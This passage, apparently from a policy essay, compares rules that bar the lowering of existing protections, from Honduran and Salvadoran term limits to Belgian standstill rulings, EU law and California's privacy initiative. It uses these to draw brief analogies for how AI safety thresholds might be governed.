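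The chamber ruled for both on 22 April 2015. The first vote was 5–0, but a judge from the opposition Liberal Party reversed his vote later that day, according to Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban*. Marsteintredet (2015), in *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*, sets out the reasoning. The judges held that the penalties violated freedom of speech and unduly limited political debate. They also accepted the claimants' argument that the ban conflicted with rights in treaties Honduras had signed, including citizens' right to run for office and voters' right to choose. A restriction on these rights could be valid if it was reasonable or socially necessary. The judges thought the ban had once met this test but no longer did, because power had changed hands without interruption since 1982 and democracy was now stable.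 They struck down the penal provision and declared the ban, the loss of citizenship and the matching part of Article 374 "inapplicable".

The free-speech argument is good, since a democracy shouldn't imprison people for suggesting a change to its constitution. Landau, who criticises the ruling, agrees that parts of Article 239 were badly drafted. But the judges could have struck down the penalties and kept the term limit. Their claim that democracy had been stable since 1982 ignored the 2009 coup.

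Landau also points out that the re-election ban was part of the original constitution. Courts that void amendments, as India's does, say they are protecting the original design from later politicians, and that argument cannot justify voiding part of the design. In a 2021 opinion, the Inter-American Court further weakened the argument that the ban violated rights. It held that unlimited re-election is not a human right and that allowing it is contrary to representative democracy. The opinion concerned presidents who stay for more than two consecutive terms, so the Honduran judges might still have had a case against a lifetime ban after one term, but they had no good case for leaving the country with no limit.

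Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a second term amid a deep political crisis. The wording of the ban on re-election has not changed. In July 2026 Alia Kafati, a Liberal legislator, proposed a law limiting presidents to two terms, because the 2015 ruling had left no explicit limit. The next day, as La Prensa reported in *Alia Kafati dice que retirará proyecto sobre reelección presidencial en Honduras*, she said she would withdraw the proposal because re-election was illegal.

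Her bill would have weakened the protection written in the constitution but strengthened protection in practice. A non-regression clause would have to specify which counts as the existing level of protection. The same question would arise if an AI company proposed to replace a strict safety rule it had stopped following with a milder one it would follow.

### El Salvador: four steps in four years

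Olmedo counts six provisions against re-election in El Salvador's 1983 constitution. Article 152 barred anyone who had been president in the preceding term from running. Article 88 declared alternation in the presidency indispensable and made insurrection a duty if anyone violated that principle. Article 248 forbade amendments to the provisions on alternation. In 2014 the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber ruled that a former president had to wait two full terms before running again, and in 2020 it added that no amendment could change this rule.

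Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019. On 1 May 2021 the Legislative Assembly, which his party Nuevas Ideas now controlled, removed all the judges of the Constitutional Chamber without a hearing. It appointed their successors the same day, ignoring the selection procedure the constitution requires.

On 3 September 2021 the new judges ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row. They argued that the ban on consecutive terms applied to the previous president, not the one in office. This reading gave the ban almost no effect, because any president seeking a consecutive term is already in office. AP's *El Salvador's President Bukele registers for 2024 reelection* reported that when Bukele registered as a candidate in 2023, some lawyers noted that any dispute over his eligibility would go to the same chamber. He won in 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote. The ruling still barred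 him from a third consecutive term.

Nuevas Ideas next changed the amendment procedure. Under the original Article 248, one Assembly approved an amendment by a simple majority and the next Assembly ratified it by two-thirds, with an election in between. The chamber's earlier judges had compared that election to a referendum, since voters could choose the legislators who would decide. On 29 April 2024 the outgoing Assembly voted, with 66 of its 84 members in favour, to add a second route that let an Assembly ratify its own amendment by three-quarters. Ana Figueroa, who supported the change, said they were "adding one more lock", according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress Amended Constitution Article 248 for Enhanced Legislative Efficiency* (2024).

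The government could easily meet the three-quarters threshold, even though it was higher than two-thirds. A reform had cut the next Assembly to 60 seats, so three-quarters meant 45 votes, and Nuevas Ideas and its allies held 57. The change let them amend the constitution without waiting for an election. The new Assembly ratified it on 29 January 2025 by 57 votes to 3. The government said it needed tools to respond to a fast-changing world, according to EFE's *El Congreso de El Salvador ratifica una reforma para cambios exprés* (2025).

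This change to Article 248 was the first of two steps in removing the term limit. On 31 July 2025, the Assembly took the second, approving and ratifying unlimited re-election within a few hours, again by 57 to 3. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, abolished the second round of presidential elections, and ended Bukele's current term two years early so that he could run again in 2027. An amendment must appear in the official gazette before the Assembly can ratify it. The party's leader in the Assembly produced certificates of publication, although the latest issue on the gazette's website was a week old, according to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025).

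The government left the first step incomplete, because the new Article 248 kept the old sentence that forbids amending the provisions on alternation. Olmedo therefore argues that the July amendment violated a limit that the same politicians had left in force when they rewrote the article. The 2020 ruling had already treated the waiting period as part of what Article 248 protects, which weakens the reply supporters could make that alternation survives as long as voters can choose somebody else. In August 2025, Ortiz Menjívar, an opposition legislator, and Menjívar Herrera had to file their challenge to the amendment with the chamber whose judges the Assembly had appointed.

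The Assembly has since applied the faster procedure to other protections. On 17 March 2026 it approved an amendment permitting life imprisonment, which the constitution had forbidden, for murderers, rapists and terrorists. The amendment's text, *Acuerdo de Reforma Constitucional N° 6* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2026), provides for ratification by the same legislature.

On 19 November 2026, Bukele applied to run for a third term. The electoral tribunal found no constitutional or legal bar and registered him in a resolution dated the next day, as Infobae reported in *Tribunal Supremo Electoral de El Salvador admite la candidatura presidencial* (2026). The election is due on 28 February 2027. If he wins, he will serve until 2033 and may then run again.

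### The defence that voters wanted it

The government says it brought the rules into line with what people want, and some evidence supports this. Besides his 2024 election result, Bukele has an approval rating of about 90 per cent, according to América TeVé's *Bukele aspira a 3er mandato en El Salvador*, mainly because his campaign against the gangs has drastically reduced violence. He also points out that eleven parties are free to field candidates. Voters who credit him with their safety can understandably object to a rule that would force him out.

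The figures measure support for Bukele, though, and the government held no referendum on the amendment. Olmedo also cites a finding that 57.9 per cent of Salvadorans thought they were likely to suffer consequences for criticising the president or the government, which makes any approval rating harder to trust. The old procedure would have let voters elect the Assembly that decided on ratification. If the government was confident of their support, it had little reason to avoid that election. Popularity doesn't explain abolishing the second round either, since a second round matters only when no candidate wins a majority in the first.

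Bukele has also claimed that 90 per cent of developed countries let a head of government be re-elected indefinitely. The Rio Times' *Bukele Files for Third Term in 2027 Vote* (2026) answers that many of these countries have prime ministers. A parliament can dismiss a prime minister at any time, but a directly elected president normally stays until the term ends.

### Rigid rules or replaced judges

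*Constraining Constitutional Change* (Landau and Dixon, 2015) calls constitutional change "abusive" when it removes democratic checks and makes those in power harder to dislodge. Politicians make these changes through amendments, new constitutions and court rulings, so each step looks like ordinary law. Scholars could draw two different lessons from how Honduras and El Salvador removed their presidential term limits.

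One view is that absolute bans invite evasion because they leave no lawful path for change. Landau and Dixon warn that restrictions on amendment may push politicians towards replacing the whole constitution, where few restrictions apply. Hernández Martínez did so in 1939, and Zelaya's opponents accused him of planning the same. The Honduran penalty for proposing changes also discouraged compromise, since legislators could not safely propose even a moderate alternative such as two terms. On this view, a limit that a large majority could relax after a long delay would have given ambitious presidents less reason to break the law.

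Any rule would have failed once the governing party had replaced the judges. The Salvadoran judges of 2021 allowed re-election without a constitutional amendment, and they could have misread a flexible limit just as easily.

Several facts favour the second explanation. Honduran legislators removed the judges in 2012 over a police law, so the rigid term limit did not provoke that attack. In El Salvador, the Assembly replaced the judges before anyone had tried to amend the limit. When it later rewrote Article 248, it could have deleted the ban on amending the rules about alternation, because the article did not prohibit amendments to itself. The Assembly left the ban in place and broke it six months later, which suggests that the politicians no longer expected anyone to enforce it.

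In Colombia and Ecuador, the survival of term limits also depended on the constitutional court. In 2010 Colombia's independent court stopped a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, although the country's constitution contains no unamendable clause. Ecuador had a lawful but demanding way to remove term limits, which involved a referendum. In 2014 its court nevertheless let President Rafael Correa's allies bypass that process and abolish the limits through the legislature they dominated, using the easiest procedure available.

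The first explanation fits the Honduran crisis of 2009 better. Congress had not yet replaced the judges, and Zelaya's opponents used the ban on proposing change as a pretext for removing him unlawfully. Rigidity therefore did harm, even if it did not end the term limits.

Rules that protect judges from removal would help only if somebody enforced them. The government that removed the Cape franchise first enlarged the Senate and the court lawfully, but the Honduran and Salvadoran legislatures broke the existing rules on judges and faced no effective resistance. El Salvador's governing party and its allies also held 57 of 60 seats and had a hugely popular president, so they could have met almost any lawful requirement. Under the country's original procedure, the Assembly elected in 2027 could have ratified unlimited re-election in time for the 2029 presidential election, if judges had ignored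 the ban on amending the rules about alternation. The two-step removal saved the government two years and let it avoid a campaign in which opponents could have made the amendment the main issue.

A less absolute rule might have allowed term limits to change without benefiting the incumbent. The Inter-American Court has said that amendments prolonging a leader's power should take effect only for future officeholders, according to Ortiz Menjívar and Menjívar Herrera. Under such a rule, Salvadorans could have abolished the limit for Bukele's successors, but he would still have had to leave office. AI companies could adopt the same principle for tripwires, so that a relaxed threshold never applied to the model whose test results prompted the change. As with term limits, the rule would need an enforcer that the party it binds could not replace.

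## European law: duties not to lower an existing level of protection

The clauses in Germany, Honduras and El Salvador were meant to rule out certain changes altogether. European law mostly relies on a milder rule, under which a government may lower a protection only if it can justify doing so to a court. Sometimes that court is in another country, where the government cannot replace the judges.

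### Where the idea came from

The rule began with social rights. Under a UN covenant of 1966, states promise "to take steps" towards fully realising rights such as health care and social security, as far as their resources allow. This gives poor countries time, but governments could also use it as an excuse to do nothing. In 1990 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR), which monitors the covenant, said in its *General comment No. 3* that states must move towards the goal as quickly and effectively as possible, and that any deliberate step backwards would need full justification.

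The doctrine grew out of that single sentence, as *Unwinding Retrogression* points out. In a 2012 letter about austerity, the committee's chair wrote that a cut must be temporary, necessary and proportionate, must not discriminate, and must leave the minimum core of each right intact. The last two conditions bind states at all times, so only the first three are specific to backward steps. A government also violates the covenant if it accepts a loan whose terms require unjustifiable cuts, according to CESCR (2016). The committee can criticise such cuts, but it cannot strike down a law.

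The French lawyer Michel Prieur argued for a similar principle in environmental law, where damage is often irreversible and future generations cannot vote. France added such a principle to its environmental code in 2016, requiring environmental protection to improve constantly in the light of current science. French judges have used it to annul government decrees, but parliament can depart from it because it is only part of an ordinary statute. The law that introduced the principle also banned neonicotinoid insecticides. In 2020 parliament allowed sugar-beet growers to use them again, and the Constitutional Council upheld the exemption. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the Escazú Agreement of 2018, a treaty on environmental information, participation and justice, lists non-regression among its guiding principles but doesn't define it.

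Many EU labour directives contain a narrower clause, which states that implementing the directive is not a valid ground for reducing workers' general level of protection. Without it, a country with higher standards might use the new legislation as an excuse to drop to the directive's minimum. The 2005 *Mangold* case showed how little the clause can achieve. Germany had allowed employers to freely offer fixed-term contracts to workers aged 60 and over, then lowered that age to 58 and later to 52. The EU's Court of Justice found no breach of the clause, because Germany had lowered the age to encourage the hiring of older people and not to implement the directive. The worker still won, on the ground of age discrimination.

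### The Belgian test

Article 23 of Belgium's constitution gives everyone the right to live in dignity and tells legislators to guarantee a list of rights, including the protection of health and of a healthy environment. It doesn't mention a standstill obligation, which judges inferred from it. The Constitutional Court can use the article against statutes because, as the Belgian Constitutional Court (2016) explains, its power of review has covered the constitution's whole title on rights since 2003. Misonne (2026), in *Les arrêts de la Cour constitutionnelle sur la zone de basses émissions*, describes a classic test in three steps:

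1. Fix the level of protection that the existing law offers, and ask whether the new law lowers it.
2. Ask whether the reduction is significant.
3. If it is, ask whether a reason of public interest reasonably justifies it.

The court applied this test in 2025 to the low-emission zone in Brussels. Since 2018 the region had banned the most polluting vehicles, under a published schedule that grew stricter every few years. On 1 January 2025 the ban was due to extend to diesel cars from 2011 to 2015 and petrol cars from 1997 to 2000. These were less than a tenth of the city's vehicles but produced 40 per cent of nitrogen emissions, according to The Brussels Times' *Postponing Brussels LEZ violates environmental 'standstill principle,' says Council of State*.

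In October 2024 the regional parliament voted to postpone this stage by two years, but a drafting error left the list of banned vehicles unchanged. The parliament passed a corrected version in March 2025 and backdated it to 1 January. Four associations and several individuals, including a child with chronic asthma, challenged the postponement in court. The Belgian Constitutional Court suspended it in September and annulled it in December in *Arrêt n° 174/2025* (2025).

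On the first step, the parliament's lawyers argued that protection had not been reduced. They said the new rules should be compared with those in force until the end of 2024, which were identical, because the authorities had never applied the 2025 stage. The court replied that the stage had legally taken effect on 1 January because the October text had failed to stop it, whatever the intention. The region therefore lost this step partly because of its own drafting mistake.

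The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, had taken the wider view that a schedule already in law is part of the existing protection, even before its later stages apply. Otherwise a parliament could cancel each stage the day before it began without ever lowering the existing level of protection. PwC Legal's *No U-turn on LEZ* (2025) interprets the September ruling in much the same way. The final judgment did not have to settle this point, which would matter in any challenge to the EU AI Act delays on similar grounds.

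On the second step, the court relied on measurements. Between 2018 and 2023 the zone's schedule had cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 36 per cent and of black carbon by 65 per cent, and the largest effect on busy roads was forecast for between 2022 and 2025. The postponement readmitted cars up to 28 years old. The court held that even a two-year delay could seriously harm people already ill from pollution.

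The region's main justification was that poorer households could not afford to replace their cars. The court found no evidence that these households owned most of the banned vehicles, and no evidence of what a slightly newer second-hand car would cost them. Poorer residents also suffered most from the pollution. The region already granted exemptions and sold day passes. A study by its own transport administration had found that 5.7 per cent of households were both deprived and owned a car, and had recommended specific help for vulnerable groups. The parliament instead let everyone keep driving the banned vehicles. The court also rejected the argument that the delay was justified because Flanders and Wallonia had postponed or dropped their own zones.

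The judges said they could not require a parliament to commission studies before it passes a law, but a parliament that lowers a protection without evidence now has a good chance of losing in court. Similar pressure to produce evidence would be valuable in an AI safety rule, because the developer or regulator that wants to relax a threshold usually holds most of the evidence about it.

### What the Brussels ruling changed

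The ban applied from January 2026, with a grace period until the end of March. The Brussels Times' *Brussels Government U-turns on fines for owners of Euro 5 diesel* reported that the regional government then announced it would not enforce fines from 1 April. The broadcaster BX1's *Report de la LEZ* described the result as a rule that applied without any real constraint. The government later set 1 July as the date for fines of €350, which would automatically turn into a one-year access pass, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels considers LEZ exemption for low-income households*.

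From 2027 the government plans to sell owners of the banned cars an annual pass for up to five consecutive years. According to the responsible state secretary, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Council of State demands stronger justification for pass* (2026), the Council of State accepted that such a balance was possible but asked for better reasons. If the scheme goes ahead, some of these cars could still be driving legally in Brussels at the end of 2031, five years after the annulled postponement would have expired. The ruling therefore protected the text of the ban much better than its effect, although owners would at least have to pay for the pass and the government has to defend it with figures.

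The court has applied the standstill obligation to other rights too. The law firm Claeys & Engels describes a ruling on a decree that ended the duty to reinstate unlawfully dismissed public staff. The legislature wanted to make dismissal more modern and flexible, but the court held that this did not justify the loss of protection. *Protecting Human Dignity* (2026), by the religious NGO VIVAT International, reports a similar outcome for cuts in aid to asylum seekers.

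The same court can still uphold large reductions. In September 2026 it upheld Belgium's first time limit on unemployment benefits, because the government wanted to raise employment and keep social security affordable. It struck down only the transitional rules, because they discriminated against the people who had been unemployed longest, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium's benefits cap for long-term unemployed is discriminatory, Constitutional Court rules*. A legislator can only partly predict from these cases what will count as a reasonable justification.

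### *Repubblika*: no going back after joining the EU

Countries must respect democracy and the rule of law to join the European Union, but the EU has struggled to enforce this after they join. The Court of Justice addressed the problem in a case about Malta, where the prime minister had wide power to choose judges. Since 2016 a Judicial Appointments Committee had assessed the candidates, though the prime minister could depart from its advice by giving reasons. After new judges took office in April 2019, Repubblika, an association that promotes the rule of law, challenged the system in a Maltese court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

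In *Repubblika* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned from Article 2 of the EU treaty, which lists the Union's values, and Article 49, which opens membership to states that respect them. It concluded that respect for these values is a condition for enjoying the rights of membership, and that a member may not change its laws so as to reduce its protection of the rule of law. Verfassungsblog (2021) called the use of Article 49 a novel step. In *Opening the door to solving the 'Copenhagen dilemma'*, Leloup, Kochenov and Dimitrovs consider non-regression a new principle of EU law.

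Repubblika lost its own case. According to the court's press release, *National provisions of a Member State which confer on the Prime Minister* (2021), EU law allows a prime minister a decisive power over judicial appointments if an independent body assesses the candidates. Malta had no appointments committee when it joined the EU in 2004, and the 2016 reform had strengthened judicial independence since then, so Malta had not regressed.

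In July 2021 the court applied the rule to a harder case, Poland's new disciplinary system for judges. The system gave cases to a chamber whose members owed their posts to a council that politicians largely controlled. The court cited *Repubblika* and ruled against Poland, holding that these changes had reduced the protection of the rule of law. In a related case, Poland ignored an order to suspend the chamber's work, and the court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, although disputes over its replacement and other reforms continued. Polish judges could hardly have forced the abolition alone, since the government had already weakened the country's constitutional tribunal.

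The contribution of the non-regression rule itself is harder to judge. EU law already required independent courts, and the disciplinary chamber would probably have failed that requirement even in a country that had always had one. The new rule would matter most when a law is acceptable in itself but worse than the one it replaces, and the judgment can be read in two ways on such laws. If the protected level is the one at accession, Malta could abolish its committee and return to the system of 2004. If it is the best level reached since, Malta must keep the committee, although a member state that never had one may continue without it. The judgment compares Malta's rules with those of 2004, but it also requires states to prevent any regression in their laws on the organisation of justice, which favours the second reading.

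### The EU–UK trade agreement

When Britain left the EU, European governments feared that it would cut standards to undersell them. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement of December 2020 therefore includes non-regression clauses that bind both sides. Article 387, reproduced in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on labour and social policy*, protects the labour and social standards in force at the end of the transition period, on 31 December 2020. Neither side may reduce them "in a manner affecting trade or investment", whether by changing the law or failing to enforce it effectively. Under a clause like this, the Brussels authorities could not have answered a complaint by pointing out that the ban was still law.

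Article 391 does the same for the environment and climate. According to the text in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change*, the protected level for greenhouse gases includes the EU's 2030 target of a 40 per cent cut and Britain's share of it. Naming future targets avoids the dispute over whether a scheduled improvement is already part of the protected level.

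The trade condition is the weak point, because a government could cut the rights of hospital staff, for instance, with little effect on its exports. In 2017 the United States lost a case against Guatemala under a Central American trade agreement. The panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour law at several companies, but that the United States had not proved a sustained pattern of failures that affected trade.

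The European clause is somewhat easier to use. In *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU-UK TCA*, a study for Britain's trade union federation (the TUC), Ortino (2022) concludes that a single breach could be enough if the complaining side proves an effect on trade or investment. In its own summary, *Protecting workers' rights using the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the TUC adds that even a potential effect would be enough.

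A dispute begins with consultations and can go to a panel of experts. If the losing side does not comply, the other may impose temporary remedies, such as suspending some of its own trade obligations. Only the EU and the British government can bring a case, and either may have diplomatic reasons not to. Unlike the asthmatic child in Brussels, a worker who loses a right cannot bring one.

Neither side is known to have taken a non-regression dispute to a panel. The first arbitration under the agreement, decided in 2025, concerned an increase in protection. Britain had banned fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat, and the EU objected on behalf of its fishing fleet. The tribunal mostly sided with Britain but faulted how Britain had weighed the effects of the ban in English waters. The lack of non-regression cases could mean that the clauses deter cuts, or that neither side thinks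 it could prove that a cut affected trade.

The agreement also contains what Gluer (2025) calls novel rebalancing provisions, which let one side take its own measures when significant differences in standards materially affect trade. Such differences can arise without any regression, for example when one side raises its standards and the other does not.

### How to tell whether a level has fallen

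A rule against lowering protection requires somebody to measure the level of protection, and most protections have several parts. A new AI safety rule might require more tests but allow a shorter pause after a bad result. With tripwires, a reviewer can sometimes avoid weighing the parts against each other by asking which models each version of the rule would stop. If the new version stops every model the old one would have stopped, for at least as long, it is no weaker. If it stops only some of those models and no others, it is weaker. If each version stops models the other would let through, the reviewer has to judge which set matters more, and a non-regression clause should name the person who decides. Under California's privacy ballot measure, amendments are instead tested against the law's stated purpose.

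The comparison has to include hypothetical models, since a company could otherwise test both versions of a tripwire on old models that neither would stop. It should also cover enforcement, because a tripwire with the same threshold but half as many evaluators may have become weaker, as the Brussels ban did without fines.

Governments often defend a reduction by pointing to a gain elsewhere. The UN committee allows for this when it asks states to justify a step backwards in light of all the rights in the covenant. A rule against such trade-offs would block sensible reforms. But almost any cut helps someone, so this defence is almost always available. A drafter can limit it by requiring the gain to go to the people who bear the loss. The Brussels parliament failed on roughly this point. Its lawyers cited a 2005 ruling in which the same court had accepted smaller noise-protection zones around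 an airport. The claimants replied that in the earlier case the legislature had offered compensating measures and relied on serious studies.

Separate baselines for a tripwire and a right to appeal seem safer than one overall level of protection. Otherwise, an AI company could weaken its test for dangerous capabilities and claim that a better complaints procedure for users made up for it.

### Whether the rule discourages improvement

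If legislators can never lower a standard again, they have a reason not to raise it. This is probably the most serious objection to non-regression clauses, because the clauses could leave people with less protection in the long run. In the Brussels case, the parliament's lawyers argued that a timetable, once fixed, should not become impossible to adjust. The court had praised the region for planning its restrictions so far in advance. But a region with no timetable would have had nothing to postpone, and the next government may see that as a reason not to set one.

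The Belgian test partly answers the objection, because a legislator with good evidence can reverse a measure that turned out badly. But the protection then depends on how demanding the judges are, and in *Mangold* the Court of Justice readily accepted the government's aim.

A fixed baseline does more to remove the disincentive to raise standards. Britain can raise its labour standards above those of 2020 and later return to them without breaching Article 387. However, the clause doesn't protect any later improvement. Drafters can also let a new measure expire on a set date unless renewed, so that a legislature or company can try a strict rule without promising to keep it. They would have to limit such trials, because otherwise a cautious company would label all its safeguards temporary.

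Another problem with the objection is that some people who raise a standard want to be bound by it, because they worry about what their successors will do. In 2022 the Brussels region extended its timetable to 2036, long after Belgian judges had begun to enforce the standstill obligation. One region's decision doesn't show how others would behave, and a strict clause would deter people who are unsure whether a standard is right from raising one.

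AI developers are often in that position, since nobody yet knows precisely where many capability thresholds should lie. A clause could set a fixed minimum that nobody may lower and let developers relax stricter thresholds above it on the basis of published evidence. This would probably deter them less than a ban on every reduction, but it would also make the stricter thresholds easier to remove.

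## California's privacy ballot measure: a right to opt out that lawmakers may only strengthen

California's legislature can strengthen the state's main privacy law by a simple majority, but it may not weaken the law unless the voters agree, however good its reasons. A Belgian parliament, by contrast, may lower a protection if it can give the constitutional court a good enough reason. California's arrangement is closer to a pure non-regression clause than anything in Germany or India.

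### What the legislature may change

Californians can propose a law by petition and pass it by majority vote, which makes it an initiative statute. The legislature can amend or repeal an ordinary statute whenever it has the votes. But under Article II of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, it can change an initiative statute only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative itself permits changes without it. According to the fact-checking site Gigafact, only one other state has such a rule, and 11 of the 21 states with initiatives let legislators alter them freely.

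The people who draft an initiative therefore decide how freely the legislature can amend it. Two measures that passed in November 2020 show opposite approaches. Proposition 22, which let ride-hailing and delivery companies treat their workers as independent contractors, requires a seven-eighths vote of the legislature even for amendments consistent with its purpose, which obstructs almost any change, including improvements. Proposition 24, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), requires only a simple majority in each house and the governor's signature, but the amendment must be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this act".

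Supporters of Proposition 24 had a recent reason to distrust the legislature. In 2018 more than 629,000 voters signed petitions for a privacy initiative, and the legislature responded by passing the California Consumer Privacy Act, an ordinary statute that later legislators could weaken. According to the findings at the start of Proposition 24, some of the bills considered in 2019, before the act came into force, would have weakened it "significantly". In the official ballot argument, published by the California Secretary of State, supporters promised voters that the measure would make privacy much harder to weaken.

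The act's statement of purpose allows amendments that improve the law's operation if they "do not compromise or weaken consumer privacy". The clause also covers every provision of the 2018 act that Proposition 24 amended or reprinted, so rights that began in an ordinary statute gained the same protection.

The legislature has strengthened the act. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, amendments that took effect in January 2025 added data from a person's nervous system to the category of sensitive information. They also clarified that personal information can include what an AI system is able to output, and required a company that takes over another to honour opt-outs already made by the acquired company's customers.

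It would be difficult for lawmakers to loosen the amendment clause first and then remove the opt-out right. The clause is itself part of the act, so a bill to loosen it would also have to further the act's purpose. The rule that gives the clause its force is in the state constitution, which only the voters can amend. Legislators also can't avoid the clause by putting a weaker rule in another statute. SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine* explains that any statute that operates within an initiative's scope counts as an amendment to it. The voters can still repeal the act, and Congress can override it with a conflicting federal law.

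### How a court tests an amendment

The leading case arose from Proposition 103 of 1988, which ordered insurers to cut their rates and required state approval for later increases. The legislature could amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only to further the measure's purposes. The legislature then exempted surety insurance from the main controls. Surety insurance guarantees that someone, such as a building contractor, will meet an obligation.

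In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption. The court identified the measure's purposes from its text and history as well as its statement of purpose. It presumed that the legislature had acted within its power, and said it would uphold the amendment if it furthered those purposes on any reasonable construction. The amendment failed even this lenient test because surety insurance was not among the kinds of insurance that Proposition 103 listed as exempt, and freeing surety insurers from rate controls did nothing to make rates fairer for their customers.

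*Amwest* suggests that a court would void a bill that exempted an industry from Proposition 24. A bill that traded one protection for another would be harder to judge. The act directs legislators to give attention to "the impact on business and innovation", and a company's lawyers would quote that phrase. But the same sentence bans weakening privacy, which seems to limit how much weight legislators can give to business. Judges who start by presuming that an amendment is valid would probably uphold a debatable trade but reject an open reduction in privacy protection.

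### The rights to withdraw

Many of the act's rights are exit rights. A person can tell a business to stop selling or sharing their data and can restrict its use of sensitive information. They can also have their data deleted, and the business must then notify the companies it sold the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The act also aims to let people move their data from one business to another, which would provide some of the portability Stanger wants for AI services.

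The measure also bars businesses from retaliating against people who use these rights, and it voids any contract term that waives or limits them. Without the ban on waivers, a company could have every customer sign the rights away in its terms of service.

For automated decisions, by contrast, the act requires a new body, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to issue regulations setting out access and opt-out rights. The act doesn't itself give anyone the right to refuse such decisions. An access right lets a person find out how software reached a decision about them, and an opt-out right lets them insist on having the decision made another way. The voters left the agency to decide which software and decisions these rights would cover, and set a deadline of 1 July 2022.

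### How the agency's rules became narrower

The agency published its first draft in November 2023 and opened formal consultation on a later one in November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. In May 2025 it issued a substantially narrower text, which its board adopted in July. The main differences between the 2024 draft and the final rules on automated decisions were these:

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules |
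|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Software that executes a decision, or replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decision-making | Software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making |
| Decisions covered | Finance, housing, education, work, healthcare, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Finance, housing, education, work, healthcare |
| Other uses covered | Behavioural advertising, some other profiling, and training some systems | None |
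| Security, fraud prevention and safety | An exception to the opt-out | No such exception |
| Adverse decisions | A special notice to the person affected | No such notice |

The change to the first row matters most. Under the draft, a bank whose staff relied heavily on a program's score would have had to offer an opt-out. Under the final rules, it need not offer one if the person involved knows how to interpret the program's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

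Removing the security exception, by contrast, helped consumers. Other exceptions were revised but kept. A business can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, which replaces a right of exit with a form of voice. Separate exceptions cover some decisions on hiring, admissions, pay and work allocation.

The agency gave mostly practical reasons. It said it wanted to focus on software that works without human involvement, which it considers riskier, to simplify compliance "at this time", and to bring California's rules closer to those of other jurisdictions. It added that it might revisit the definitions later to strengthen privacy.

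The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises and answers public comments on the narrower text, records objections from both sides. Business groups thought even the new definition could cover routine tools for hiring or tracking performance, which they said voters had never meant to regulate. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had argued that the earlier draft exceeded the agency's authority and intruded on the work of the legislature and governor.

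Other commenters said the new definition would let companies avoid the rules by adding a token reviewer. They pointed to New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which they said employers had avoided that way, and to research showing that people tend to defer to automated recommendations. They asked the agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency replied that the duty to analyse the output already implied enough time and resources, and that a company with a sham reviewer would be breaking the law.

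The critics have the stronger argument. An outsider can rarely tell whether a reviewer analysed a score or just approved it, and businesses don't have to publish their risk assessments. If the agency thought the rule already required enough time, it could have said so in the text without changing what the rule required.

### Whether an agency may narrow what the legislature may not

In a strict legal sense, the agency took nothing away. The 2024 draft was never binding, and before these rules Californians had no working right under the act to opt out of automated decisions. The final text increases protection compared with the law in force, which is the comparison a Belgian court would make. The critics were comparing it with what they thought voters had been promised.

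The amendment clause would not have helped them, because it limits only statutes that the legislature passes. The act separately authorises the agency to "adopt, amend, and rescind regulations" that carry out its purposes. Regulations must still be consistent with the statute, and where the voters wrote a precise requirement, the agency treats it as binding. When a commenter asked for "annual" to be deleted from the definition of a cybersecurity audit, the agency answered that the act requires yearly audits and that it "cannot amend the CCPA".

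The statute gave the agency far more discretion over automated decisions. The agency told a business commenter that its mandate is not restricted to "solely" automated decisions, so by its own account it could have covered more software, but it was not obliged to. A court might well reject rules that offered no meaningful opt-out. Between that minimum and the 2024 draft, the agency could apparently choose any definition it could defend, and the amendment clause does not stop it from narrowing the definition again after the rules take effect.

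The agency is also easier to influence than the voters. The governor appoints two of its five board members, including the chair, and all five serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the AI industry, and that the final rules reflect such concerns. This doesn't prove that he caused the changes, since the agency also had hundreds of public comments to consider. But a governor can press the agency for a narrower regulation even when he could not lawfully sign a bill weakening the act.

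Delay also reduced the protection. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, four and a half years after the deadline for writing the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives later dates for some related duties. Businesses must start complying with the risk assessment rules in January 2026 but need not send the agency their first summaries until April 2028. Cybersecurity audit certificates are due between 2028 and 2030, starting with the largest companies.

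The drafters could have defined automated decisions in the act itself, as they did with the right to stop the sale of data. That would have stopped the agency from changing the definition, but one written in 2020 might have fitted later AI systems badly. It might be better to let the agency write the details but forbid it to weaken them unless it meets the same test as the legislature. An AI safety law that leaves its capability thresholds to a regulator would need a similar rule, or the regulator could raise the thresholds without any change to the protected statute.

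### Article 22 in Europe

A 1995 EU directive already required member states to give people a right concerning automated decisions. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), began to apply in 2018 and gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

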